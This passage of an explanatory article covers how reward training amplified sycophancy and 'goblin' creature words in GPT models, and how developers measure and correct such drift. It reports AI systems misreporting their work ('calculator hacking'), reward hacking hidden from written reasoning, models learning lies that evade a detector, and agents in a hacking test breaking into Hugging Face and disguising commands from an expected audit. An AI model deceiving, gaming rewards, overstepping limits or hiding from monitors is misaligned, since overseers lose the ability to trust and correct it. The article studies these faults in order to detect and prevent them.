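A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The original count of "goblin" and "gremlin" had therefore missed part of the habit, and a count of every animal would have included many harmless mentions.

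GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often in production than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. This is consistent with the loop, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the account doesn't show how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from rewards.

Any rise that GPT-5.5 inherited from the fine-tuning examples would have shown up in a comparison with a release from before GPT-5.1, but not in a comparison with its starting model.

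Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, says that the model must not mention goblins, the other listed creatures or any other animal unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request.

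### What would have caught them sooner

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Creature words in GPT-5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Known count of the feature before launch | None | None |
| Main statistic available | User approval, which looked good | Word use after launch, up 175% and 52% |
| How OpenAI used it | Gave it more weight than testers' doubts | Judged the level not especially alarming |
| Slice that helped to find the cause | None reported | Personality setting |
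| Time from launch to main remedy | About four days | About four months |

Measuring a named feature, sycophancy, would probably have been enough to detect the problem in GPT-4o. Sycophancy was a known risk, researchers had published tests for it, and the change was obvious to users within days. The most useful prompts to test would have been requests for personal advice. OpenAI later wrote that it had not made this use a primary focus and had since seen how many people relied on ChatGPT for it.

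A screen of the whole vocabulary could have flagged the creature words, since live traffic provides enough answers to measure even rare words. Splitting the November count by personality might also have revealed the source four months earlier, if the words were already concentrated in one personality.

The difference in delay has more to do with harm than with the quality of the statistics. Flattery could lead people into bad decisions, and OpenAI could quickly restore a previous version. An occasional mention of a goblin was harmless or even charming, so there was less urgency. That gave the words time to enter the training data for a later model.

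### Measuring sycophancy since 2025

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. The first detailed sycophancy figures appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). It reports scores on fixed conversations that resemble real use, where a lower score means less sycophancy, and results from a random sample of live answers.

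| Model | Offline score | Change in live rate from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

The offline score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, close to the reductions in live use. This agreement is encouraging, because an offline test is useful before launch only if it predicts how the model will behave with users. The comparison used the version of GPT-4o that was current in August 2025, so it does not measure how sycophantic the withdrawn April update was.

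OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the grader that assigned this score also produced the test results, some of the improvement could reflect the model learning what that grader penalises. Thumbs ratings had the same weakness when they served as both reward and test. A separate grader, or human judgements of a sample, would be an independent check.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of live traffic. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept one per user and selected those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, which left about 38,000. They used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

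It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because they produced the most cases, even though the rate was higher for spirituality.

Anthropic points out that people pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. However, the extra pushback explains little of the gap in sycophancy. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra 6 points would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a point. Hearing one side of a conflict, which Anthropic also mentions, may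 matter more.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios based on these patterns. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. In the test, the models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so the rates are not comparable with the 9% from ordinary traffic. Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data.

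Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 also measured the opposite fault, "wet blanket" responses that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these responses, which a sycophancy score alone would not have shown.

### Searching live traffic and forecasting before launch

Developers have also tried to find faults that nobody has identified yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether the assistant was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

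One discovery was a habit that the post calls "nagging opt-ins". The assistant ended eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user.

This method is better at detecting irritating habits than flattery, which tends to improve a user's mood. It could also miss a tic that appears once in each of thousands of conversations, because no single user would see a pattern.

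Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated before launch how often a candidate model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the candidate write a new final answer to each, and used AI graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After launch, they applied the same graders to live traffic to check the forecasts.

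OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2.

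None of the 20 categories covers sycophancy or verbal tics. Three come close to the habits that preference training can amplify:

| Answers per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

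An alarm that compared these forecasts with GPT-5.2's live rates would have missed a 2.5-fold rise in how often the model encouraged emotional reliance. It might also have sounded for false certainty, whose rate hardly changed. Williams and colleagues attribute many of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system, such as how each handled tools, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

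Live traffic is noisy too. A typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may have caused some of this variation. The simulation also cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Models rarely classify real conversations as tests. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a sycophancy test might behave better on it than it does with users. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with about 99% to 100% of conventional test cases.

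Outside auditors lack this private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance but much less reliable than a developer would want for a launch decision.

The researchers also searched the conversations for new kinds of misalignment. The only significant one they knew of was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An audit of simulated conversations would have found this before GPT-5.1 launched. Creature words were becoming more common in ChatGPT's responses during the same months, but the researchers were looking for misalignment, and they did not count frequent mentions of goblins as misalignment.

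## Deciding whether a shift is a fault, and correcting it

An alarm shows that a model's behaviour has changed, but the change may not be bad. If a model agrees with users more often, it may have started flattering them, or it may have stopped contradicting users who were right. Before correcting anything, a developer needs to know what caused the shift and whether people would object to it if they could see all of it.

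### Finding the cause

The easiest step is to run the same prompts through every saved checkpoint, starting with the pretrained base model, to see which training stage changed the rate. This check is useful because intuition about the responsible stage can be wrong. When the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied Gemini's usual fine-tuning data to a pretrained-only version of the model, most safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together. Later stages such as reinforcement learning contributed less than the team had expected. The team does not extend this finding to other models, but a developer who blamed the reward in such a case would be correcting the wrong stage.

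If the rate changed during reinforcement learning, the auditor should next compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt with and without the feature, separately for each reward signal. OpenAI traced the goblins this way. The comparison needs few answers per prompt, since at a feature rate of 10%, a sample of 32 answers contains at least one with the feature about 97% of the time. The auditor should record the average of e^(βr) in each group as well as the average reward, because under strong training the average reward can suggest the wrong direction of change.

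A reward gap shows that a signal could have caused the rise. To test whether it did, the developer can rerun training without that signal and keep everything else the same. Repeating the original run with a new random seed shows how much the rate varies by chance. OpenAI's goblin fix did not isolate the signal's effect, because the company also filtered the training data and retired the Nerdy personality.

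Removing one signal at a time can mislead when several act together. In the invented version of the GPT-4o update described earlier, three changes of 0.06 each moved the reward tilt from −0.15 to +0.03. Removing any one of them lowers the tilt to −0.03, so across three separate reruns, each change would look like the sole cause. Measuring every signal's contribution to the tilt avoids this mistake.

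People then have to judge the feature with other qualities held fixed, as they did in the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Raw win rates can understate or overstate how much people like a feature. In the reward models' training data, an answer with list-like structure beat one without it 65.5% of the time, but people judging the rewritten pairs preferred the structured answer close to 90% of the time, about as often as the reward models did. As described earlier, people slightly preferred jargon in the training data but clearly disliked it in the rewritten pairs. The prompts also differed, so rewriting may not explain all of either change.

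The 100 pairs per feature used in that study are enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. If people choose the version with the feature in half of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% requires about 780 pairs.

### Judging the policy as a whole

People can approve of every answer a model gives and still reject the model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) suggest in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that raters often prefer text that agrees with them, even if they don't want a model that is sycophantic overall. OpenAI makes a similar point about its models' references to goblins, which were hard to object to individually.

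The RLHF objective averages a score given to each answer separately, so it cannot represent a preference for compliments in 10% of answers but not in 90%. If a compliment slightly raises each answer's score, adding compliments to more answers always raises the average.

Praise also becomes less informative as a model gives it more often. Suppose that half of all drafts are good, and that a model praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. A praised draft then has an 80% chance of being good. If training raises the two rates to 95% and 85%, that chance falls to 53%, so the writer learns almost nothing from praise. A rater who reads a single warm comment on a single draft cannot detect this change.

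Papadatos and Freedman measured a similar pattern in Starling-LM, a small open model. They asked it to comment on 200 poems, with and without a statement of the user's opinion. The comment was more positive than the one given without an opinion 70% of the time when the user claimed to like the poem, and 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it. Each comment might pass as honest criticism, but comparing them shows that the model shifted its comments toward the user's opinion.

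A developer can test which model's overall behaviour people prefer by showing judges 20 answers from each of two unnamed models and asking which assistant they would rather rely on. If compliments rose from 10% to 45% of answers, the judges would see about two in one batch and nine in the other. A rise to 13% would not be noticeable in 20 answers, so for small shifts the developer should instead state the two rates and ask judges which they would choose. Sycophancy is easiest to see when answers to two users with opposite views are shown side by side.

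A rating records only a first reaction, and a rater who doesn't know the facts cannot penalise a false statement. A direct test would have the same people rate advice immediately and again later, or before and after learning the truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates the second comparison. Its low-cost labelers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, while its high-cost labelers recognise lies and prefer the truth. These preferences are assumed, so the experiment shows what follows if hasty and informed judgements differ, but doesn't measure how much they differ in real people.

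### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

If people judge the shift a fault, the most direct correction is to change whatever rewarded it, by dropping a reward signal or by retraining the reward model on pairs in which the response with the feature is rejected. Shapira and colleagues argue that developers often cannot remove human bias from the preference data, and propose offsetting it with a penalty.

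They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that show the feature no more often than the starting model does. This divergence has two parts. One compares how often the two policies show the feature. The other compares the relative probabilities of answers within each of two groups, those with the feature and those without it. Keeping the RLHF policy's relative probabilities within each group makes the second part zero. If RLHF would raise the feature's rate, the first part shrinks as the candidate's rate rises towards the RLHF policy's, so the best choice is the highest rate allowed, which is the starting model's.

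Subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer with the feature produces exactly this policy. The subtraction multiplies those answers' weights by e^(−βλ) and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The odds of the feature after training are then

starting odds × (M₁ / M₀) × e^(−βλ)

where M₁ and M₀ are, as before, the averages of e^(βr) among the starting model's answers with and without the feature. The odds stay where they began when

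λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, training does not raise the rate and the penalty is zero. This is Theorem 6.

In the example of a model that compliments users in 10% of its answers, the reward gap is log(55/45), or about 0.2007. At β = 10, M₁/M₀ is therefore e^2.007, or about 7.44, and the penalty equals the reward gap.

| Penalty at β = 10 | Answers with a compliment after training |
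|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 4% |

If the reward depends only on the compliment, this penalty cancels it entirely and training changes nothing. If other qualities also affect the score, with equal spread in both groups, training can still improve them while compliments stay at 10%.

The right penalty can depend heavily on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier case where 1% of answers without compliments were outstanding, the right penalty falls from 0.79 at β = 0.5 to 0.09 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. A developer who tuned the penalty in a trial run with lower optimisation pressure would therefore over-penalise compliments in the full run.

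Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single global penalty, which holds only the average rate steady. For example, if two prompts both start at 10%, and the first has a reward gap of 0.2 while the second has none, a shared penalty of about 0.14 at β = 10 keeps the average at 10%, but the first prompt rises to 17% and the second falls to 3%.

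The correction also preserves any sycophancy in the starting model. If that model endorses 40% of false claims, the corrected model will too. The penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, because agreement with a true claim is welcome. The developer therefore has to identify those prompts as well as the answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty end to end, and they leave open whether it would preserve the other benefits of preference training better than a cruder penalty does.

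### Tests of a sycophancy penalty

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a cruder version. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations. About 400 labelled examples were enough for 94% accuracy on held-out data. A probe trained only on opinion questions had treated all agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions with right answers and, on these, counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

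They scaled the probe's score to vary about three-quarters as much as the reward, then subtracted it from the reward. For each poem, they drew up to 32 comments from OpenChat-3.5 and kept the one with the highest corrected reward. As the number of draws increased, the gap between comments to users who liked a poem and comments to users who disliked it narrowed, whereas it widened with the original reward model, UltraRM.

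Selecting with Starling's reward model, by contrast, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. The researchers suggest this may be because Starling's reward model was trained only on synthetic preferences. They also suspect that it was too small to learn to favour flattery.

The experiment measured one kind of sycophancy, on a task close to some of the probe's training examples, and did not test whether the selected comments were better criticism. Best-of-N is also a weak test of a detector, because it can only pick from answers the model already gives. Reinforcement learning can keep shifting the policy towards answers that the probe scores wrongly.

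*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a newer method that doesn't need an agreement detector. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Answers score well when they are more common than the group predicted. Under the paper's assumptions, when the other answers in a large group are truthful, an answer that repeats the user's view receives a negative reward on average and a truthful one receives zero. The paper does not prove that training on this reward makes a model less sycophantic.

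### When the count falls but the behaviour remains

When a penalty relies on a detector, undetected cases keep their full reward. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of compliments and always misses the other 20%, perhaps the subtler ones. The table shows the effect of ideal reweighting in the compliment example at β = 10.

| | Rate the detector reports | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 10% |
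| After training, no penalty | 36% | 45% |
| After training, penalty of 0.2 | 7% | 20% |
| After training, penalty of 1 | Below 0.01% | 14% |

Both penalties help, since the true rate would otherwise reach 45%. But a developer who relied only on the detector would report a drop in compliments even though they had become more common.

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens with real training. They built 65,000 examples in which a model answers a question about facts in its instructions, either truthfully or with a lie. In one, a chief financial officer asks whether an app's recommendations have caused any problems, and the model's instructions include the fact that the app showed unsuitable content to children. They used a lie detector that reads the model's activations to help label the data. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

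Under these scores, lying gets less reward on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Even a detector set to raise almost no false alarms caught about 35%. To gain reward by lying, a policy therefore mainly had to find the lies that the detector missed. Some models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that keeps drawing new answers from the policy, learned to do this and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. With a more accurate detector or a stronger KL penalty, GRPO produced honest models.

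DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains the model on a fixed set of answers, so the model has little opportunity to discover new lies that escape detection. All these models had earlier training in honesty, which may have made honest outcomes easier to reach.

Google saw a related effect in one run when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

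If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall. The run with the pressure was small, was not part of a production model, and involved hacking rather than flattery, but an alarm based on the model's vocabulary would have shown an improvement.

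In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) works out when a penalty has this result. In the model, an agent facing a task it cannot solve can cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or give up, and it loses the reward if a monitor catches it cheating. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, cheating subtracts 0.02 and concealment subtracts another 0.05. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, open cheating earns 0.08 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.73, while giving up earns nothing. Concealed cheating becomes worse than giving up only when the monitor catches more than 93% of it.

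On tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, the same penalty can make it work honestly again. Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating altogether, for instance by repairing the test that the agent exploits, because the agent then gains nothing from concealment. For sycophancy, the equivalent is a reward model that gives no extra credit for flattery, detectable or not. This remedy can miss flaws too, since developers tend to repair the ones that their monitors reveal.

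Hochberg recommends using a second monitor, which plays no part in training or in choosing between versions, to check whether a model has stopped cheating or only learned to hide it. Suppose 20% of episodes contain concealed cheating, and the training monitor catches 10% of them while the independent one catches 60%. The training monitor would then flag 2% of all episodes and the independent one 12%. If the cheating had stopped, neither would flag any. The comparison fails when the two monitors share weaknesses, so a developer who trains against a probe might check the result with human judgements or with pairs of users who hold opposite views.

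Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models earned reward for passing visible tests and were penalised when a probe detected deception. In 75 of the 119 runs with low probe scores, the pass rate was more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on the full set, so a low score was weak evidence of good behaviour. However, larger penalties were associated with better behaviour. The gap in pass rates exceeded 30 points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty.

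### Can developers keep repairing the reward?

The hopeful view is that such drifts are gradual and measurable, so developers can find and repair a flawed reward before it does serious harm. OpenAI comes closest to this view in its account of the goblins. It describes the episode as an example of rewards shaping behaviour in unexpected ways, and says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models and fixing problems at their root.

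Hochberg names several people on the other side. Yoshua Bengio has warned that current attempts to reduce misalignment may select for concealed cheating. Baker and colleagues found that a penalised model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent, and concluded that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on a model's reasoning and accept some loss of performance. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them could teach models to evade the monitors.

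Creature words spread over several releases, but flattery in GPT-4o became obvious within days of a single update. The reweighting formula is consistent with both, because when the log-odds of a rare habit grow steadily, its percentage can seem to jump suddenly. In Hochberg's model, concealed cheating that is rare at first takes time to spread, so a penalty may appear to work for a while before it fails.

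Another objection is that monitors mostly catch what someone thought to count. Both OpenAI cases support this, since no launch test covered sycophancy and the first goblin count happened only because one researcher asked for it. Vocabulary screens and model-written comparisons reduce the problem for habits that are visible in the text. They help less when finding the fault requires checking the answer against the facts, as when a model agrees with a user who is wrong.

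Another objection is that people share the bias they are supposed to judge. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater who shares the user's misconception will sincerely prefer the answer that agrees with it, and asking more such raters would not help. But in the tests with rewritten pairs, people mildly disliked most of the features that reward models favoured, so their judgement could have corrected the models. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight. Such feedback would remove raters' misconceptions but could introduce other biases, since the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose sycophantic answers more often than people did.

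The most serious objection is that a capable system might keep a statistic steady while misbehaving. This can happen without intent. Hochberg cites an experiment in which language models, penalised for using certain words in their reasoning, substituted other words and kept the same method. Concealment can also be more deliberate. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see, and the incident does not show that training against a monitor caused the behaviour.

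These cases bear more on cheating than on mild habits of style. Merely counting a feature, such as mentions of goblins, puts no pressure on a model to hide it. That pressure arises only when a developer penalises the feature. The hopeful view is therefore strongest for visible habits that developers measure but do not train against. It is weakest where a detector's output feeds into the reward and the hidden version of a behaviour receives nearly as much reward as the open one.

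Outsiders can rarely tell which situation they are seeing, because developers hold the training records. Hochberg proposes that companies tell an independent body, for each fix, whether it penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether a monitor not used in training later confirmed that the behaviour had changed.
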